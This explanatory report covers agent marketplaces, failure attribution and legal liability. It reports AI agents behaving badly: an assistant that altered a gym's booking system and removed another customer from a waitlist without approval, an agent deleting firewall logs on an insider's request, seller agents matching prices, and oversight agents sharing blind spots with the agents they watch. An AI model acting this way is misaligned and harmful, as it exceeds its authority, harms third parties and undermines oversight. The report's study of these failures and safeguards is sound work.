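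Agents that run on the same model may also change suppliers at the same time. Suppose two caterers can each handle 100 orders a day and each receives 80. The first raises its price slightly. If a fifth of its customers leave, the second caterer gets 96 orders and can still fill them. But if one model chooses for all 80 customers, they may all leave at once. The second caterer then gets 160 orders and has to refuse 60, while the first has none. If the agents all respond to the refusals in the same way, they may all switch back the next day.

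Anthropic's experiments showed that similar agents often make the same choice, though they didn't test switching between sellers. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated game where each player can cooperate or betray the others, the agents all turned to betrayal in the same round, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more because they will have different histories and often different models, but if 300 customers use the same popular shopping agent, the agents acting for them might not vary much.

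### Rules for the whole market

A customer can give its own agent better instructions, but it can't stop the other agents from flooding a booking system or matching prices. These problems need rules from the marketplace operator. The table compares possible rules with the evidence from the experiments above.

| Failure | Market rule | Evidence from these experiments | What the rule could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
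| Agents struggle with long lists of sellers | Rank by fit and return a short list | Tested: better search and shorter lists raised welfare | A ranking that favours the operator's own agents |
| The fastest seller wins | A response window that holds all offers until a set time | Bansal and colleagues measured the problem but not this remedy | Poor choices among the offers collected |
| A seller promises one item twice | Stock reservation | Wang and colleagues ran no market with this rule | Items that the seller also offers elsewhere |
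| Goods are missing or worse than advertised | Accurate inspection, with payment in escrow | Recalculated for inspection, but not run | Faults that appear after payment |
| Sellers keep prices high | Monitoring of prices across all agents | Anthropic removed private messages, which didn't stop the matching | Sellers whose prices match for innocent reasons |
| Agents flood a shared system | A quota for each principal | Anthropic saw the flooding but reports no test of quotas | One principal with many identities |
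| Agents all switch at once | Transaction delays and a market-wide circuit breaker | Anthropic saw identical choices, but not this kind of switching | Shifts too slow to trigger the breaker |

The platform could easily add a response window, holding all the hotels' offers for 15 minutes and then showing them to the venue agent together in random order. Indirect evidence suggests this would help. When Bansal and colleagues placed three identical businesses in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of them about equally often, so their preference for the first proposal may depend on offers arriving one at a time. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third business more than half the time. Random order would prevent sellers from exploiting such a bias, but the model would still choose badly.

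Stock reservation requires a single record of each item. When a seller accepts an offer, the platform marks the item as taken and rejects any later acceptance until the first deal fails or expires. In the conference example, this would stop a hotel's agent from promising the hall to two organisers. But a customer could reserve halls it doesn't intend to use, so each reservation needs a short time limit or a deposit.

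The platform must also identify items correctly. BazaarBench's original markets blocked listings whose titles didn't match anything in the seller's stock, but this stopped only 26 of 318 attempts to list an item the seller didn't have. Some of the other attempts were for items the seller had already sold. A check that follows each item through every sale would probably work better than one that compares titles.

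Escrow would not have helped much under BazaarBench's rules, because both sides had confirmed the bad deals and the escrow holder would have released the money to the seller. For escrow to work, the buyer needs a reliable way to inspect the goods, and the software has to reject any confirmation made before the delivery date.

To detect collusion, the operator can compare sellers' prices with their costs over time. If the caterers' costs fall by a fifth and none of them lowers its price, somebody should investigate. But a higher price for flour can make every caterer raise its prices in the same week, so matching price changes don't prove collusion. The operator could also have sellers send sealed quotes to each customer, which would make it harder for sellers to follow one another's prices. But customers would then have more trouble knowing what a normal price is, and those with weak agents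 might lose the most.

Quotas divide a limited resource before agents start to compete for it. If a booking system can handle 6,000 requests a minute and serves 200 principals, each could send 30. The limit has to apply to each principal, because an agent could otherwise start ten copies of itself and get ten times the share. Equal quotas waste capacity when some principals are idle, so the operator could let others use the unused capacity.

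To keep agents from all switching suppliers at once, the operator could delay each switch by a random time of up to an hour. In the example of the two caterers, the first few customers to move would fill the second caterer's spare capacity, and the rest would see that it was full before they cancelled their old orders. If too many agents still moved at once, a market-wide circuit breaker could pause new switches, much as stock exchanges halt trading after sharp falls in price. However, the pause would also hold up an organiser with a good reason to change caterers that afternoon, and a dishonest seller might trigger it to keep its customers from leaving.

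### Separated and steerable markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how closely a whole economy of agents should connect to the human one. They call the strength of that connection permeability. In a highly permeable economy, a crash among agents would quickly cost people money. They compare this risk to the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else.

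A separated market would put barriers between the two economies. Agents could trade in their own currency, and the operator could limit how much of it anyone exchanges for ordinary money. If the conference organiser converted $1,000 into agent credits, it would lose at most $1,000 in a market crash, as long as its agent couldn't also sign contracts in dollars.

Separating an agent market from the ordinary economy works better for some goods than others. Agents could trade computing time or access to data while rarely dealing with the ordinary economy, but a hotel wants dollars for its hall. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless. They also point out that no single actor controls how permeable the barrier is. If people began to sell agent credits for dollars outside the marketplace, the barrier would weaken regardless of what its operator intended.

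A steerable market uses rules and incentives to move agents towards goals that people have chosen. One proposal, which draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on fairness, gives every user the same amount of agent currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources. If two users want the same holiday apartment, one agent can give way in return for a payment and later spend it on something its user wants more. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would rather have what another user ended up with, including any leftover currency.

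Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent may bid more skilfully. Tomašev and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and the results of Project Deal support it. Everyone there started with $100, but the people represented by Opus got better prices. The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one to bid for them.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which agents earn currency for work towards a public goal such as reducing pollution. Someone would have to choose the goal fairly and measure progress well, or agents could collect the rewards without doing useful work. The researchers suggest enforcing the rules with oversight agents that can watch transactions faster than any person could, backed by regulators who can remove offenders. The oversight agents might share blind spots with the agents they watch,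 as Anthropic's shopkeeper and its manager did.

The paper proposes these designs but does not test them in experiments. It suggests that agents in high-risk sectors might have to prove themselves in a sealed market before entering an open one. Operators could also test new market rules in a sealed market first. Magentic Marketplace and BazaarBench are both sealed markets with public code, so an operator could try a response window or stock reservation there before imposing it on real hotels and their customers.

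## Tracing a failure and deciding who answers for it

Testing market rules in advance won't prevent every failed booking. Suppose the conference organiser pays an outside caterer $2,400, and on the first morning staff at the hall turn the caterer away because the hall normally allows only its own kitchen staff. The caterer won't refund the money. The organiser has to find out what went wrong and who should bear the loss.

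### Five sets of records for one booking

The organiser has its supervisor's log, each of the three suppliers has a log of its own agent, and the marketplace records the messages it delivers. The relevant entries might look like this:

| Time on that log's clock | Who recorded it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Organiser | The supervisor asks for a hall that allows outside caterers |
| 09:41 | Venue supplier | The agent reads the hotel's terms: outside caterers only by written agreement |
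| 09:44 | Venue supplier | The agent reports "outside caterers: yes" |
| 09:45 | Marketplace | It delivers the report, which came from version 2.1 of the agent; its tests covered version 2.0 |
| 09:50 | Organiser | The supervisor asks the catering agent to order lunches |
| 10:32 | Catering supplier | The agent forwards a caterer's warning that the hall usually bars outside firms |
| 10:29 | Marketplace | It delivers the warning to the supervisor |
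| 10:35 | Organiser | The supervisor tells the catering agent to go ahead and pays $2,400 |
| 11:10 | Travel supplier | The agent buys fares for the right dates |

If the organiser logged only the messages that agents sent to the supervisor about the hall, the venue agent alone would seem to be at fault. The catering supplier's log and the marketplace's delivery record show that the supervisor had also received a warning before it paid. The organiser can use the travel supplier's log to rule out that supplier's agent.

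To support this kind of reconstruction, each log needs at least:

- the job, the agent and its version, with the model and instructions it was using
- everything the agent received at each step, as well as what it produced
- each tool call, with its inputs, result and any error
- the permission the agent used and who granted it
- any human approval, with the information the reviewer saw

Developers often leave out the second item, which makes failures much harder to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failed runs in full and had software look for the cause. The software found the right step 30% of the time with the full record, but only 17% when they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system. They also judged that developers couldn't reliably trace at least 21% of the 184 failures in an older collection that contains only outputs.

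Full logs are bulky, and in this job they would contain guests' medical notes, so the organiser has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. It also has to keep agents from changing them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs.

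### Joining the records and what a signature proves

In the table above, the marketplace seems to deliver the caterer's warning three minutes before the catering agent sends it, because their two clocks are set differently. Investigators can work out the order of messages without relying on clocks if every message has a unique identifier and lists the earlier messages it responds to.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a record of this kind, mainly for factories where agents direct robots. Each message is

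*m* = (*a*, *π*, *C*, *φ*, *σ*)

where *a* is the author, *π* the content, *C* the list of messages it acts on, *φ* the effect the author intends and *σ* the author's signature. At regular intervals, the system computes one fingerprint from all the messages in that period and gives it to every party. If anyone later alters a message, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Suppliers may not want competitors to read their agents' working notes. A supplier could give the marketplace only fingerprints of its private logs and reveal the relevant entries in a dispute. The fingerprints would show that an entry hadn't changed since the supplier made it, but not that the supplier had recorded everything.

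As with an Agent Card, the signature on "outside caterers: yes" ties those words to the venue supplier's key but doesn't prove they're true. It also doesn't prove that the agent had permission to answer, or even that the agent, not an employee with the same key, wrote the message. Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a key. If somebody does, the signature identifies the wrong party.

A list of cited messages can also mislead. Du and Chen describe an attacker who holds a valid key and behaves normally until a particular innocent message is present, then sends a harmful command that cites it. The harm would not have happened without the innocent message, so a test of causation alone would put the blame on whoever sent that message. Audita therefore finds a party culpable only if that party's own signed conduct also broke a duty on a list agreed beforehand.

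Missing records are harder to handle than forged ones. Audita ignores any message that fails its checks, but when a message is missing, it reports a range of possible responsibility. It can't account for influence outside the record, such as a phone call in which the hotel's manager told the venue supplier that caterers were welcome.

### When no single step decides the outcome

In the failed booking, the $2,400 would have been saved if either the venue agent had reported the hall's condition or the supervisor had acted on the warning. Which of these failures counts as the decisive mistake depends on which researchers' definition is used.

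*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. Here, that was the venue agent's mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from later steps that carry or expose it, which also points to the venue agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. They attribute the failure to an agent that was responsible for catching an earlier mistake and missed it. If the organiser had told the supervisor to check the hall's rules before paying, they would blame the supervisor.

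The first definition is useful to a developer who wants to stop the error at its source, and the third to one who wants to know why the check failed. The organiser can't use either to work out how much each party should pay.

Some failures have no decisive step in the first sense. Suppose the venue agent books the hall for the wrong month and the travel agent sends the speakers to the wrong city. Either error alone would stop the conference, so correcting just one would not prevent the failure. Under a test that corrects one step at a time, neither agent would be held responsible. *DCFA* (2026) would choose whichever correction reduces the failure most, which still produces a single culprit.

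Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, instead search for every smallest set of messages whose correction makes the job succeed. The search gives two separate sets of one message each for the $2,400 loss, and one set of two messages for the conference with two independent errors. They tested it on 24 small arithmetic jobs in which a planner, two solvers and an agent that combined the results ran on a small Qwen model. It found the right sets every time, while a test that corrected one message at a time missed every case that needed two corrections.

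These were easy conditions, because the researchers had planted the errors and already had the correct messages to put back. The search also depends on complete records. In a separate set of simulated workflows, hiding a random 10% of the links between messages reduced the share of fully correct answers from 100% to 55%. A supplier that withholds its log could have a similar effect.

Testing also takes many more runs as jobs grow. Checking each of *n* messages alone and every pair of them takes 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 runs, which is 106 for 14 messages. Li, Song and colleagues cut the average number of runs in the simulated workflows from 56 to 25 by skipping messages that couldn't have affected the result.

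Du and Chen turn such sets into a degree of responsibility:

*ρ* = 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|)

Here |*X*| is the number of messages that must change together to prevent the outcome, and |*W*| is the number that must be held fixed while testing that change. The venue agent's false report and the supervisor's payment each score 1, because changing either one is enough to prevent the outcome. The agents that chose the wrong month and the wrong city each score ½. The scores describe how much difference each party made, but they don't have to add up to 1, so a court or insurer couldn't use them directly as shares of the loss.

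The test means rerunning the job with a message changed. *Audita* can do this exactly only if it can restore the same models and settings. An agent on a supplier's server may behave differently the second time, so investigators would have to repeat the run and report a probability. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) runs a step many times and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. In either case, investigators need simulated hotels and caterers, or the test will make new bookings.

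### How accurately software finds the culprit

Reading all five logs by hand might take a day even for a small job, so developers have tried giving the task to language models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark in which a model identifies the agent and step responsible for a failure from the record of the run.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
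|---|---|---|
| Best methods on Who&When in 2025, as Du and Chen report them | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 on short Who&When runs | 67% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 on long Who&When runs | 82% | 36% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues' method with full records | 66% | 30% |
| The same method with outputs only | 54% | 17% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the Opus figures. The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29. Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may act many times in a run. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score for identifying the step in long runs, at 39%. Its lead over Opus 5 is probably not a real advantage, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 long runs, in which the two models would differ by a single run.

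Models may hold more information about a failure than appears in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of small open-weight models as they read each record. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. An investigator could use this method with an open-weight model, but it requires examples of already-diagnosed failures.

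Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues' expert annotators agreed only moderately about the responsible step on their first pass, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues scanned all of Who&When for the content-filter crashes that ended many Magentic-One jobs, and counted 25 runs in which the final answer came from the surrounding software. The benchmark's labels still list an agent as responsible in all 25, and in 21 that agent is not the supervisor, which is the one that crashed. Wang and colleagues also found a second, independent fault in 34 of the 95 failed runs they studied closely, and a label with one name can't represent both faults.

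An automatic report is useful for choosing which log to read first, but a marketplace shouldn't use it to charge suppliers. If these reports identified the right agent 66% of the time and the marketplace billed suppliers based on them, about 34 of every 100 bills would go to the wrong supplier. Suppliers would also have a reason to write logs that make another agent appear to be at fault.

### From the agent to the party that answers

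When an agent causes a loss, a person or company has to answer for it, because the agent can't pay. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't restore them. The user had asked for a class but hadn't explicitly approved either action. Tracing the failure to the assistant doesn't settle who is responsible to the other customer, because the user, the assistant's supplier and the gym's software company could each blame the others.

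The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency asks that a human be accountable for the outcomes of a multi-agent system and that records connect those outcomes to the agents' actions. The law firm Mallesons expects Australian organisations to be liable in many cases for what their agents do or fail to do. Neither position settles how to divide a loss when the agents belong to different organisations.

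*Audita* borrows four questions from negligence law: was there a duty, did the party breach it, did the breach make a difference, and what harm followed? If we assume duties that a marketplace might reasonably set, applying these questions to the $2,400 distinguishes each party's responsibility better than looking for one culprit.

| Party | Duty | Did it breach the duty? | Did the breach make a difference? |
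|---|---|---|---|
| Venue supplier | Report the hall's conditions accurately | Yes | Yes |
| Organiser | Have its supervisor resolve warnings before paying | Yes | Yes |
| Catering supplier | Pass on warnings and wait for an answer | No | No breach to test |
| Travel supplier | Book the right dates | No | No breach to test |
| Marketplace operator | Tell customers when a version is untested | Yes, if it stayed silent | Unclear: version 2.0 might have made the same mistake |

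Responsibility for a failure depends on who wrote the duties. If the marketplace's rules did not require anyone to announce new versions, the operator would not be in breach, even though a warning might have helped customers.

A sensible way to set duties is to give each one to the party that can do something about it.

| Party | What it controls | What it can't control alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, known weaknesses it publishes, notice before it changes a model | The tools and instructions a supplier adds |
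| Agent supplier | Choice of model, instructions, tools, testing, its own log | What the supervisor does with its report |
| Marketplace operator | Admission, message formats, delivery records, removal | Decisions inside an agent |
| Deploying organisation | Permissions, budget, payment checks, human reviewers | The design of hired agents |
| User who starts the job | The accuracy of the request, and approvals based on clear information | Facts that the screen doesn't show |

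Here the organiser deploys the supervisor, and each supplier deploys the agent it hires out. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns that involving several actors can diffuse accountability. It says organisations should define responsibilities with outside vendors and tell users about an agent's capabilities, its access to data and their own responsibilities. An employee who approves a payment without seeing the caterer's warning has little chance to prevent the loss.

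Control alone isn't enough to decide who should answer for a failure. A small supplier might have full control over a faulty agent but no money to pay for the damage. A model developer may be able to fix a weakness once for thousands of suppliers, but may not know that any of them uses its model to read hotel contracts. The parties need to agree on who answers in these cases before a job begins.

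### Contracts, indemnities, insurance and disputes

A contract between the organiser and the venue supplier can list the supplier's duties and set what it pays if it breaches them. For the hall, the contract could require a source for every statement about the rules and make the supplier responsible for money the organiser spends relying on a false statement. Suppliers usually want to limit their liability. If the venue agent's fee is $60 and the contract limits liability to that fee, the organiser recovers at most $60 of the $2,400 loss. A higher limit gives the supplier more reason to test its agent, but it will probably raise the price.

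An indemnity is a promise to cover a loss or claim that falls on the other party. Suppose the catering agent leaves a guest's allergy out of the order and the guest sues the organiser. If the catering supplier had given the organiser an indemnity, the supplier would have to cover the claim, within whatever limits they agreed. The organiser would still have to deal with the guest, and the indemnity would be worth little if the supplier went bankrupt.

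Insurance can help with that problem. If a policy covered the $2,400 loss with a $1,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $1,400. But insurers rely on customers having losses at different times. If 1,000 organisers used the same faulty agent in one week and each lost $2,400, they would lose $2.4 million in total. An insurer might therefore exclude faults in a shared model, or charge more when many of its customers depend on one. It would also want to know whether an agent's wrong decision counts as an accident, a professional error or a poor purchase, because separate policies often cover these.

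These arrangements don't settle disputes about what happened. Suing to recover $2,400 makes little sense if the lawyers cost $5,000. The marketplace could offer a cheaper procedure in which both sides submit their signed logs and an arbitrator decides within two weeks, perhaps with the payment held in escrow until then. The arbitrator should be independent of the operator, because the operator's own delivery records or tests may be in dispute. If a supplier fails to produce its log, the arbitrator could rule against it on any point the log could have settled. This would encourage suppliers to keep good records, though it would be harsh on one that lost its log in a system failure.

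### What EU law covers

Contracts can't remove every legal duty. Three EU laws matter most here, and each covers less of the conference job than its subject suggests.

The **AI Act** gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses one in its work. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system.

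The EU has postponed the logging duty, which Du and Chen describe as already in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

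Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. If the organiser used a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it could become a provider even if it had built nothing. The provider must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply parts of its high-risk system that covers the information and technical access it needs from them. A supervisor that hires agents during a task has no time to negotiate one, so the marketplace would have to include it in its standard terms.

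Booking a hall and lunches isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties wouldn't apply to the conference. However, since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them. It has no separate role for agent marketplace operators. An operator might count as a distributor if it supplies other companies' systems, but that would depend on how the sale works.

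The **Product Liability Directive** applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, through the national laws that implement it. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's server, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even without negligence. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for injury, property damage or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. The organiser's $2,400 loss is purely financial, so the directive doesn't cover it.

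It could cover the guest with the allergy if a defect in the catering agent caused the injury. If more than one company is liable, the guest can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to settle their shares. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the guest shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This helps a guest who can't read five sets of logs, and makes it harder for suppliers with poor records to defend themselves. Suppliers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the guest.

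The **Digital Services Act** requires platforms where consumers make contracts with traders at a distance to trace those traders, but exempts most small firms. Under Article 30, an operator must collect a trader's name, contact details, identification, payment account and any trade register number before the trader can offer goods or services, then make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable.

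This leaves out a marketplace where only businesses hire agents, including the one in the conference example. If a person could hire the same travel agent for a holiday, the operator would probably have to trace its supplier. The duty should also apply to a trading platform where a consumer's agent buys from a hotel's agent, because the consumer is still making the contract. But the law doesn't mention agents, and a platform could dispute who made the contract. Where the duty applies, the operator has to identify the business behind a listing, but it doesn't have to identify each agent or test what the agent does.

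### What official guidance leaves open

Governments have also issued advice that addresses groups of agents more directly than these laws do. The ministry responsible for Singapore's framework announced it in January and described it as guidance for organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, published the five-country guidance on 1 May.

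| | Singapore's framework | Five-country guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks about several agents | Assess risks such as miscoordination, conflicting goals and collusion, and define responsibilities with outside vendors | Keep one audit log of all exchanges between agents, and record who granted each permission |
| Does it bind? | No | No |
| What remains for the parties to settle | Who pays when agents from different organisations cause a loss together | Who is legally accountable, which each organisation should define in its own policies |

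Singapore's framework recognises that testing becomes harder when agents cross organisational boundaries. Version 1.5, from May 2026, also treats the use of an agent supplied or operated by an outside company as a factor that makes failure more likely. That is a reason for the conference organiser to give hired agents less authority, but the framework can't make a supplier open its logs.

The five-country guidance describes a case much like the failed booking. Several agents approve a payment, and nobody can tell from the scattered logs which one caused the error. The guidance's remedy is one log for all exchanges, which is straightforward for a company that runs every agent. In a marketplace, someone has to host the log, pay for it and decide who may read it. A written policy also binds only the organisation that adopts it, so the organiser and the venue supplier could each have a policy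 that assigns the same loss to the other.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out giving the catering agent guests' medical notes. For security, they refer readers to the Zero Trust Architecture of the US standards agency NIST, under which a system checks every request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. Private companies don't have to follow it. Following it would help a hotel confirm that the venue agent may make a booking, but it doesn't determine who pays if the booking is wrong.

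Reid and colleagues point out that certain risks fall to no existing actor, so some harms would remain unassigned even if every organisation followed this advice. If a hundred venue agents each send requests at a rate their contracts allow but together overwhelm a hotel's booking system, none of their suppliers has breached a duty. The hotel has lost business, and its only remedy may be to persuade the marketplace to write a new rule.
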